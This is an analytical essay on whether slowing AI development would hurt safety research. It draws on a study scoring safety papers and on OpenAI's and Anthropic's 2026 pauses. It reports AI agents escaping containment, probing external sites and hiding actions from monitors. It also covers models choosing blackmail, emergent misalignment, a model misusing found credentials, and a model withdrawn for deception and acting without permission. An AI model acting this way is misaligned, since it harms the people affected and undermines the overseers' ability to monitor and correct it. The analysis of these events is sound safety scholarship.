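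Wang and colleagues found differences between developers, which are some evidence that adoption of the available safety methods is uneven. They couldn't show what caused the differences, but it seems unlikely that all developers were using the methods equally well.

The argument's weakest premise is that safety slows a company down. Companies don't need a law to make them adopt RLHF or other methods that improve their products, but they do need one, or at least a strong moral commitment, to adopt an expensive test that might delay a release and that customers will never notice. So the argument applies mainly to safety work that adds little or no capability, which is the kind that satisfies claim C. Companies have less reason to use safety research the more completely researchers separate it from capabilities.

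This is a case for regulation, not against safety research. Regulation depends on that research, because a government can't require a test that nobody has developed. The 2023 signatories wanted experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules for every developer. If those rules had existed and been binding, careful companies would have had much less to lose by following them.

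## How much published safety research needed the newest models

Before Belrose argued that a pause would starve safety research, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said publicly that good safety research depends on highly capable models. If they are right, claim B fails for any slowdown that delays the next models. Checking how many published safety results needed a frontier model is a partial test of their view.

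### The companies' case

In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company calls the need to do safety research on frontier systems a major reason for its existence. It gives four arguments:

- The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, and researchers may be unable to make progress on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
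- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

Some of these arguments count more against a pause than others. A method that needs a large model doesn't necessarily need the newest one. Once some model is good enough for Constitutional AI, researchers can keep improving the method on that model for years. During a pause, they could also look for evidence of danger in the strongest existing model. The argument about near-human-level systems is the hardest to answer, because nobody would build those systems during a pause.

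Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also feared that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers with systems far behind the frontier. As a compromise, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first prioritized safety research over releasing it.

Other parts of the same document fit claim B better. Anthropic planned to deliberately train dangerous traits into small models to study them safely, and ruled out doing this with models capable of serious harm. It also described a scenario in which making AI safe proves almost impossible, and suggested that people might then put their collective effort into safety research "and halting AI progress in the meantime". That plan only makes sense if useful research can continue during a halt.

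In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, and wrote that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise. This goal of differential progress assumes that somebody can tell the two apart. One of his examples of better-aligned models was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made from GPT-3 when GPT-3 was two years old.

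How much researchers can learn from older models depends partly on how smoothly AI develops. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that people in the field disagreed about the release of ChatGPT because some expected continuous progress and saw a chance to learn, while others expected sudden jumps and saw a setback. Continuous progress would also make research during a pause more useful, because lessons from existing models would be more likely to apply to the next ones. A company that justifies releasing models to learn from them by saying progress is continuous therefore has less reason to dismiss research on older models.

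OpenAI has since suggested that a slowdown might help safety research. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it wrote that empirical safety work could inform whether the whole field should slow down to study its systems more carefully as it approaches recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

Critics suspect that the frontier argument is an excuse to build profitable models. The companies do have an interest in making it, but that doesn't show whether it is true.

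### Scoring 521 contributions

In 2026 a researcher tested the argument on 521 safety papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025, taken from three annual reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each one along with its publication date, the models used and information about the most capable model of the time. It then scored from 1 to 4 how far the central result depended on frontier capability. Forty-four contributions had too little evidence for a score, which left 477.

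| Score | Meaning | Contributions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needed no AI model | 59 (12.4%) | A mathematical definition of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designer wanted |
| 2 | Needed only non-frontier models | 248 (52.0%) | Latent adversarial training, which makes models more robust by disturbing their internal activity during training |
| 3 | Capability-assisted: stronger models improved the result, but weaker ones could also establish it | 157 (32.9%) | Agentic misalignment, in which models acting for a fictional company resort to blackmail |
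| 4 | Frontier-dependent: the result needed a frontier model | 13 (2.7%) | Deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers |

Far more than 13 of these projects used a frontier model, but a paper scored 4 only if it contained evidence that its central result needed one.

The blackmail study tested leading models of 2025, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. But DeepSeek-R1, which the scoring model placed below the frontier, chose blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario, and Llama 4 Maverick also chose it after a small change to the prompt. Researchers without access to the leading models could therefore have discovered the behaviour. Testing the leading models showed that it also occurred in the systems companies were about to rely on.

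Deliberative alignment is a less convincing example. OpenAI demonstrated the method on o1, a frontier model, and didn't establish the central result on any weaker model, but this doesn't quite show that the researchers needed a frontier model. They did need a model that could reason at length, and in late 2024 that required one close to the frontier. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 could soon do the same, so the work didn't depend on a frontier model for long.

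Overall, 64% of the scored contributions were made without help from a frontier model, and another third would have been possible without one. This is strong evidence against the claim that safety research generally requires frontier models. It is consistent with the weaker claim that better models often improve the research.

### Where stronger models mattered most

Highly cited work depended somewhat more on capable models than the collection as a whole. The top quarter of papers by citations per year included 96 scored contributions, of which 45% scored 1 or 2, 48% scored 3 (capability-assisted), and 7% were frontier-dependent. That 7% is only seven papers, but they make up more than half of all the frontier-dependent work in the collection. By comparison, 29% of the capability-assisted contributions and 14% of those scoring 1 or 2 were highly cited.

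Citation counts can't show whether results from frontier models are more important or papers about famous models just attract more readers. Employees of frontier laboratories contributed to 36% of the papers with known affiliations, but to 52% of the highly cited ones. They have better models than other researchers, but also better publicity and more colleagues who might cite them.

Papers from the laboratories are a better test of the frontier argument, because their researchers could often use the best models available. Nine of these papers (6.1%) were frontier-dependent, compared with three (1.1%) from everyone else with a known affiliation. Laboratory papers were also more often capability-assisted, at 47% compared with 28%. Still, another 47% of laboratory papers scored 1 or 2, meaning that the work didn't depend on access to the best models.

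The subfields differ more than any of these groups:

- In evaluation, where researchers measure what models can do and how they behave, 62.5% of the work was capability-assisted. It was the only subfield in which the median score was 3.
- In control and monitoring, 8.9% was frontier-dependent, the highest share in any subfield. These researchers design safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them, and a model too weak to try is a poor test.
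- In interpretability, 86.5% of 104 contributions had scores of 1 or 2, which is consistent with how much researchers learned about induction heads from tiny models.
- All 43 theoretical contributions had scores of 1 or 2.

A pause would therefore affect evaluation and control more than theory or interpretability. The loss in evaluation might matter less than it appears from the numbers, though, because there would also be fewer new models to evaluate.

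Dependence on strong models rose abruptly and then levelled off. Before 2023, 88% of contributions had scores of 1 or 2. That share dropped to 61% in 2023 and stayed between 61% and 65% through 2025, although models improved greatly in those years. The frontier-dependent share fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. That decline may be chance, since the 2025 share is only five of 268 contributions, but there is no sign that the field is becoming more dependent on frontier models.

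Influential researchers also tended to use both open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones, which companies don't release for download. Among 330 contributions for which the models were known, 64% used both kinds, 26% used only open models, 8% used only closed models that companies sell access to, and 2% used only a company's unreleased models. In the highly cited group, 72% used both kinds and 13% used only open models. Researchers often used the closed models for routine work such as grading answers or writing test data, and could keep doing so during a pause if the companies still offered them.

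### An estimate of what a pause would cost

These scores allow a rough estimate of how a pause would affect research output. The calculation is only an illustration and isn't part of the 2026 study. Suppose a pause leaves work with scores of 1 and 2 untouched, stops all frontier-dependent work, and lets a fraction $k$ of capability-assisted work go ahead. As a share of normal, the remaining output is

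$$\frac{307 + 157k}{477}.$$

Output is 81% of normal if half of the capability-assisted work continues ($k = 0.5$), 97% if all of it continues, and 64% if none does. The same calculation gives larger losses for other groups where strong models mattered more.

| Group | All capability-assisted work continues | Half continues | None continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored contributions | 97% | 81% | 64% |
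| Highly cited contributions | 93% | 69% | 45% |
| Frontier-laboratory papers | 94% | 71% | 47% |
| Papers from other known affiliations | 99% | 85% | 71% |

Nobody knows the right value of $k$, but it should be close to 1 at the start of a pause. Researchers would keep every model they already had, so even some frontier-dependent work could continue. The harm to research would come later. Suppose researchers normally use models that are a year old. During the first year of a pause, they would have the same models they would have used anyway. By the end of the third year, their models would be two years older than the ones they would otherwise have had.

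A pause can lower safety researchers' output without leaving them worse off, because it gives them more time. If the next generation of models is 12 months away, researchers can do 12 months of work before it arrives. If a pause delays it by another 12 months and output drops to 81% of normal during the pause, they can do the equivalent of 21.7 months of normal work. Even at 64%, the total is 19.7 months. By this measure, a pause would set safety research back only if it stopped nearly all of the work or led to a rush of development afterwards that used up the time gained.

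But a count of papers is a poor measure of progress because it treats every paper as equally valuable, and the 13 frontier-dependent ones may be worth much more than the others. If each were worth 36 ordinary papers, losing all 13 would remove half the collection's value but less than 3% of its papers. A ratio of 36 seems high as an average, though it would be reasonable for a few results that changed what everyone else worked on.

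Counting papers also misses how they depend on one another. A hundred papers might develop safety methods on small models, but they are worth less if nobody can check whether the methods work on a large one. Researchers who can't do frontier work will probably move to other projects, so the count might stay the same while they work on less important questions.

The loss would be most serious if the underlying technology changed. One sceptic compared safety research without frontier models to trying to make a Boeing 787's jet engines more reliable when the only aircraft available are propeller planes from the Second World War. Another participant in the discussion replied that a safety method isn't durable if the next change in technology can break it, whether or not there is a pause. That is a sensible standard for the final result, but researchers often can't tell whether a method meets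 it until they have tried the method on something new.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The scores are uncertain. The researcher labelled ten of the papers by hand, and the language model agreed on only five. All five disagreements were between scores of 2 and 3, and in four the language model gave the higher score. It tended to give a 3 when a larger model worked better, while the researcher gave a 2 if a weaker model had already established the main claim. The capability-assisted share of 33% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

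The hand check provides little evidence about frontier-dependent work, the category that matters most to the companies' argument. None of the ten papers was in that category under either set of labels. Even if the model had scored too low a quarter of the papers in the full collection that deserved a 4, a sample of ten would very likely have included none of those mislabeled papers.

In a larger and more reassuring check, the researcher had the model score the same 100 papers under three sets of instructions. It gave no paper a 4 under the standard instructions or the stricter ones. Under instructions that encouraged it to find frontier dependence, it gave 5% of the papers a 4. The capability-assisted share varied between 30% and 40%. Frontier dependence therefore seems rare in this collection under any reasonable version of the rubric, if the language model's reading of the papers can be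 trusted.

More seriously, the collection contains no unpublished work from inside the companies. A company that studies a dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model may never publish the result, and such work is more likely than most to need that model. The 6.1% for laboratory papers could therefore be well below the true figure for all laboratory research.

Researchers also choose questions they can answer with the models they have. A university team without access to a frontier model won't take on a project that requires one, so the project never appears in the published record. The small number of papers from outside the laboratories that needed a frontier model could therefore reflect a lack of access as much as a lack of need. Researchers at the laboratories had access and still rarely wrote such papers, which weakens this objection, but secrecy also affects what the laboratories publish.

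The scores are also relative to the frontier when each paper was published. An ordinary model of 2025 would have been a frontier model in 2023, and it exists because companies kept developing AI. For example, the work on latent adversarial training scored 2 partly because it used Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model that was well behind the frontier in 2024 but had been released only in 2023. Capability-assisted work jumped in 2023, just after capable chat models became widely available, which suggests that much later research needed models of roughly that quality. If development had stopped in 2019, many contributions that scored 2 would have been impossible.

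This objection is strong against a halt lasting decades but much weaker against a short one, because the published record suggests that researchers could do years of work with today's models. The record can't show how long that work would remain worth doing, or how much more researchers would have learned from the next generation of models.

The collection also ends in 2025, before AI systems were doing a substantial share of research. If safety researchers come to rely on AI systems to run their experiments, they may need strong models even to study weak ones.

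### Emergent misalignment, from GPT-4o to open models

The history of one finding shows more clearly how safety research moves from one model to another. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, using only examples of computer code with security flaws. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, proposed violence as a quick way to get money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it worries them because companies routinely fine-tune models for specialised jobs without expecting their other behaviour to change.

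GPT-4o was a strong commercial model, but after o1 it was no longer OpenAI's best. Other researchers soon reproduced emergent misalignment in open models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work that produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports instead of insecure code. A single, very small addition to a model's parameters was enough, which makes the effect easier to explain because researchers have much less to examine than when training has altered the whole model.

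Domingues and colleagues then compared eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, using 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They found that two models could have almost the same overall rate of misalignment but behave badly in quite different ways. They also used GPT-4.1-mini as one of two judges and GPT-5 to help sort the test items by subject. Their study is a good example of how stronger closed models can assist research without being the models studied.

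The effect doesn't carry over to every smaller model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) took 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters and fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. They then asked both copies to complete 240 neutral sentences, one of which began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

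Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs. These were DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 235 billion. Three others became misaligned in only one run. Larger models were more susceptible overall, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect.

The training data seems to explain part of the disagreement about small models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which insecure code did not make a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters misaligned, but medical data made about 42% of its answers misaligned. For a related model with 8 billion parameters, medical data made 0–9% of answers misaligned. The effect can also change abruptly with model size. In one set of experiments with Qwen2.5 models, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment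 persona* (2026) reports almost no effect at 14 billion parameters and a strong one at 32 billion.

This result supports one of Anthropic's arguments, that researchers need to see how safety properties change with scale. An earlier study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters had found that larger models were, if anything, less misaligned, though the result wasn't statistically significant. A team with only those models could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about larger ones. But the later result came from large open models that weren't the most capable of 2026, so a pause that began that year would have left researchers free to use them.

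Open models also let researchers find a remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model at regular intervals during fine-tuning and found that misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of its task. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. They couldn't do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders the intermediate copies. Instead, they made the model learn in much smaller steps, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and preserved almost all of the model's performance on the task.

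## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show what happened to safety work when a company stopped part of its AI development, whereas published papers describe safety research done while development continued. Both pauses followed incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Astra slowdown could be the first time a frontier laboratory had agreed to slow one of its own models over cybersecurity.

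The pauses were short, and nearly everything known about them comes from OpenAI. They are still a useful practical test of claim B, that development can slow without stopping safety work. Much of the safety work continued during the first pause, but during the second, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models.

### What stopped and what continued

| | August pause | September pause |
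|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running a model that can act through software) for the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products | Work on less capable models, and tests in which AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research environment |
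| How long it lasted | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August | 11 days, until 1 October |
| What ended it | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and stricter requirements for training | Repairs to flaws that those tests revealed, better monitoring and a ban on internet access during frontier training |

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the two-week pause seems to have begun in late July. The company's newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, said the aim was to slow some of the most advanced training runs to speed up work on safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Sam Altman saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment. He was using differential progress to justify an absolute slowdown.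 Anthropic said at the time that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, but by November it too had delayed a model (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

The largest run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

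OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. It said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. The company said the pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it must have begun around 20 September, several days before the announcement.

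### Priority for safety work, but no exemption

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Its August documents contain no exemption for safety research. The company fairly quickly restored a more restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

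A second restriction followed on 7 August, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have "Critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and also during development for those at the Critical level. Work on Astra therefore had to move to more secure environments. On 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move, and OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment jobs first. A safety researcher who needed Astra could still lose days or weeks, though probably less time than a capabilities researcher.

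Even so, a good deal of safety work went ahead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that most of the Astra-class reinforcement learning between 20 July and 6 August, measured by the graphics processors (GPUs) assigned to it, was meant to test safety and security improvements. A rule against all reinforcement learning on the newest models would therefore have stopped some of the work that made it safer to resume training.

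The company also designed a new test of whether a model would attack the computer systems around it when its task was very hard or impossible. It used the hardest problems from a cybersecurity evaluation and added decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI published these results four days after the largest run restarted, so it probably did most of the work while that run was paused.

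The test is good evidence that evaluation can continue while a company delays its next big training run. It is weaker evidence that Astra was safe, because OpenAI ran the test itself and a model may behave better if it recognises a test. The test also required access to Astra, which outsiders did not yet have. Claim B held here because OpenAI had delayed future versions of Astra and kept the current version available for study.

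Safety researchers had fewer options in September. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Neither this article nor The Tribune's account of the company's statement mentions an exemption for safety research. OpenAI's wording does not make entirely clear whether the halt covered every evaluation or only those in which a model used tools. Researchers might therefore have been able to ask a frontier model written questions, but not to watch it carry out a task on a computer.

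### When running the model is the danger

In September, OpenAI was worried about what its existing models might do whenever they ran with tools. A model that can get out of its test environment is equally dangerous whether an engineer is using it to improve a product or a safety researcher is studying how it behaves. People who propose a slowdown usually imagine evaluation continuing while training stops, which works if the danger comes from the next model rather than from running existing ones.

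Safety evaluations may be riskier than ordinary use. To learn whether a model will break into a computer system, researchers have to give it tools and something to attack. Some of the agents in the July incident were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

The two pauses differ less than they appear to in the table. OpenAI's first response in July had also cut off tools for its frontier models, including those in safety experiments. But the company soon began to let individual jobs resume, and continued to hold back mainly reinforcement learning for future products. The September pause covered evaluation throughout.

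OpenAI then needed an evaluation before it could end the September pause, so it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Some of these weaknesses let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

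Published accounts don't identify the models in those tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company continuously tests its containment with teams of its strongest models. If it also used its strongest models in September, it made an exception for the safety work it most needed. If it used weaker ones, they may have missed escape routes that a stronger model would find. A complete ban on running dangerous models would therefore have made it harder to learn when the ban could safely end.

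Eleven days without evaluations is a small loss for a research programme. Researchers could still study weaker models, work on theory or analyse results they already had. Long or frequent pauses would set research back more, especially in evaluation and control, the fields that relied most on strong models in the 2026 count of published papers.

In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company said Astra was not one of the models it had paused, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Without the internal tests, OpenAI might have released a model that was less honest with users than the one it replaced.

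Whether evaluation can continue during a slowdown thus depends partly on having a secure place to run the models. Stronger isolation is expensive, and OpenAI said that raising its security standards had caused great cost and delay. But a laboratory can prepare a secure facility before an emergency, so that it could stop training new models and keep studying the ones it had.

Some safety work would still have to wait for new models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wants such models to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents, but adds that this need must not excuse recklessness. His argument is stronger against a slowdown by one company than against a general slowdown, which would also delay the systems that people need to defend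 against.

### Where the computing power went

A pause can free computing power for safety research, but the company has to decide to use it that way. OpenAI, for example, reported that in the week after it restricted Astra on 7 August, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

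These percentages also reveal roughly how large the two groups were. Let $A$ be the original Astra allocation and $O$ the allocation to everything else. Then

$$0.172\,O \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad O \approx 2.9A.$$

Astra-class models' share of the GPUs therefore fell from about a quarter before the restriction to a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* summed this up as "The compute moved rather than stopped".

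OpenAI doesn't say how much of the work on other models was safety research. It says researchers found other uses for computing power they could no longer use on Astra. Some of those uses were probably capabilities research, since nothing in the restriction prevented it. Delaying one model therefore slows a company's overall progress less than the delay suggests, unless the company also limits what people do with the freed computing power.

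Other accounts put more emphasis on safety. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, said the company had shifted resources towards safety. Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that 5% to 10% of compute had moved from training new models to safety. OpenAI's posts of 18 August, 1 September and 6 September contain no such figure, so outsiders have little to check Chen's figure against.

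Chen's 5% to 10% could include a lot of monitoring or none, depending on what counts as safety. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. The system checks for dangerous behaviour inside the model and in its actions, and alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity within 30 minutes if they can't rule out a serious violation. This makes training safer, but it is part of running capabilities work rather than research into better safety methods.

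OpenAI had made a larger promise in 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July of that year. Several unnamed sources, whose accounts agreed, told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to this and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between quarterly budgets.

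The 20% pledged in 2023 and Chen's 5% to 10% are shares of different totals. The pledge was a share of a fixed stock of computing power, and OpenAI has since acquired far more. If its total has more than quadrupled, 5% of the new total is larger than 20% of the old one. Chen was also describing a transfer that he said had already happened, whereas the pledge was a promise. The Superalignment episode is still a good reason to want regular published figures. OpenAI's managers withheld the GPUs that safety researchers asked for because they had other priorities, not because of any technical obstacle.

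### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed a rule making capabilities work wait for safety work. The proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

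*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed safety cases in which developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as development. OpenAI's proposal would apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run, whereas its 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level.

A safety case for a training run might rest on three claims: the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, its environment would contain an attempt, and monitors would catch whatever got out. Suppose a harmful attempt occurs in one run in ten, containment fails against one attempt in 20, and monitors miss one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, a harmful attempt escapes undetected in one run in 2,000. But if every model that can escape can also hide from the monitors, the figure is one in 200.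 Most of the difficulty in making such a case is showing that the safeguards don't fail together.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs.

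The guidelines ask developers to gather several kinds of evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes checks on training data for tasks that reward cheating, and limits on how often a model may recognise a test before the run has to stop. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because rewarding or punishing it could teach the model to hide its intentions. Developers should also keep records of what agents did that nobody can alter.

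According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, a training run would need approval from a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto it. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

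Like a conditional pause, this arrangement would give capabilities researchers a reason to help safety research succeed, but OpenAI would apply it to each training run.

The safety work would still depend on some capabilities work. OpenAI wants developers to test their containment with checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) from frontier runs, which nobody can do until a frontier run has started. This may be why the proposal requires documentation before "continuing" a run. A company could train for a while, stop to examine a checkpoint, and go on if the results were good. OpenAI had done something similar in August, when it used smaller runs to gather evidence before restarting the largest one.

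The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or the use of finished models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The blogger thezvi thought the proposal was far better than existing practice but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted more people to have a veto, ideally including the board. This seems well founded, since all the officials on the list work for the company and at least two of them are responsible for its research progress. He also wanted companies to treat a model's attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it.

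By 18 November, OpenAI had said that it had introduced safety cases, that models needed a safety review to advance to the next stage, and that its requirements were slowing releases. It had not shown that a weak safety case would stop a training run its managers badly wanted.

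## Anthropic's delayed model and its exemption for safety work

OpenAI announced no exemption for safety research when it paused training in August and September 2026, but Anthropic wrote one into a rule of its own that November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic's staff may use it for safety work but not for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule depends on claim B, that safety work can continue while development slows, and on someone being able to tell the two kinds of work apart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to write a version with a longer delay into law.

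### The argument for slowing down

In July Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including chief scientists and company co-founders. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, later put the number above 1,300. They read the letter as a request for the option to slow down. They support preparing that option because doing so would cause little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves.

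In his September essay, Amodei gave up claim A, that safety work can succeed without slowing development, and said that companies must slow capabilities now. He wrote that he had seen little sense in the 2023 pause because he couldn't see what researchers would have done with the extra time. In his view, the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or cheating, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

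That is a strong endorsement of claim B from the head of a company that had called access to frontier models a major reason for its existence. If safety researchers can keep learning from today's models for another year or two, they can wait for the next ones. His view of 2023 seems too harsh, since RLHF began with video games and most of the safety work published that year didn't depend on frontier models. But he was talking about agents that deceive people or attack computers, and researchers did need later models to see much of that behavior.

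Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking adequate time to align and safeguard each model, not halting training. Outside evaluators would confirm that companies had taken that time. The length of the slowdown would therefore depend on how quickly the safety work went, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to put more people on that work.

### What Anthropic stopped and what it continued

Anthropic took its first measures before either essay appeared. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a practice task, such as repairing software, in which a model acts and receives a score. Pausing the riskier ones mainly slowed training.

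The cyber evaluations were safety work, since they show a developer what attacks its model could carry out. But Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during such tests. According to an account of Anthropic's share prospectus in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, one model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed settings. As in OpenAI's September pause, the danger came from running the model, so a blanket exemption for safety work would have let the dangerous tests continue.

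Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't good enough by then. The company wanted the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that Anthropic also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

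Smaller-scale research and development continued. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a note in which Amodei says that this work will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Small experiments can find better training methods with little compute, and the company can then use those methods in the large run. Only Anthropic can estimate how much time this will recover, but if it were a third of a six-week delay, the next model would be four weeks late.

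The company also moved dozens of technical staff from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to alignment, security and monitoring. More than 100 others were to follow, including leaders of capabilities work, according to Diario TI. These transfers may help safety more than the six weeks do, because they increase the staff working on safety while reducing the staff working on capabilities. They also show how much the skills overlap. An engineer who has run large training jobs has a good idea of how they can go wrong, and can take what she learns about alignment back to her old team.

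Much of Anthropic's work during the delay served a purpose besides safety. Protecting the weights keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and also protects the company's most valuable property. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic was revising its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment, and better tasks and cleaner data will probably make the next model more capable too. Anthropic was also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own for security reasons, and Claude had sped up writing it. That part of the security work benefited from AI capabilities, but the company could do it with models it already had.

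Outsiders can't check the dates because, as *Same Song, New Ticker* in the newsletter Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The company had told investors in a prospectus in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. The delay was probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it ends only when Anthropic decides that its own work is good enough.

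### How the exemption works

The 14-day rule restricts use of the new model but doesn't stop capabilities research. An engineer can still design a better architecture by hand or with an earlier Claude model. The rule is therefore much easier to follow than a halt to capabilities research, but it is also much weaker.

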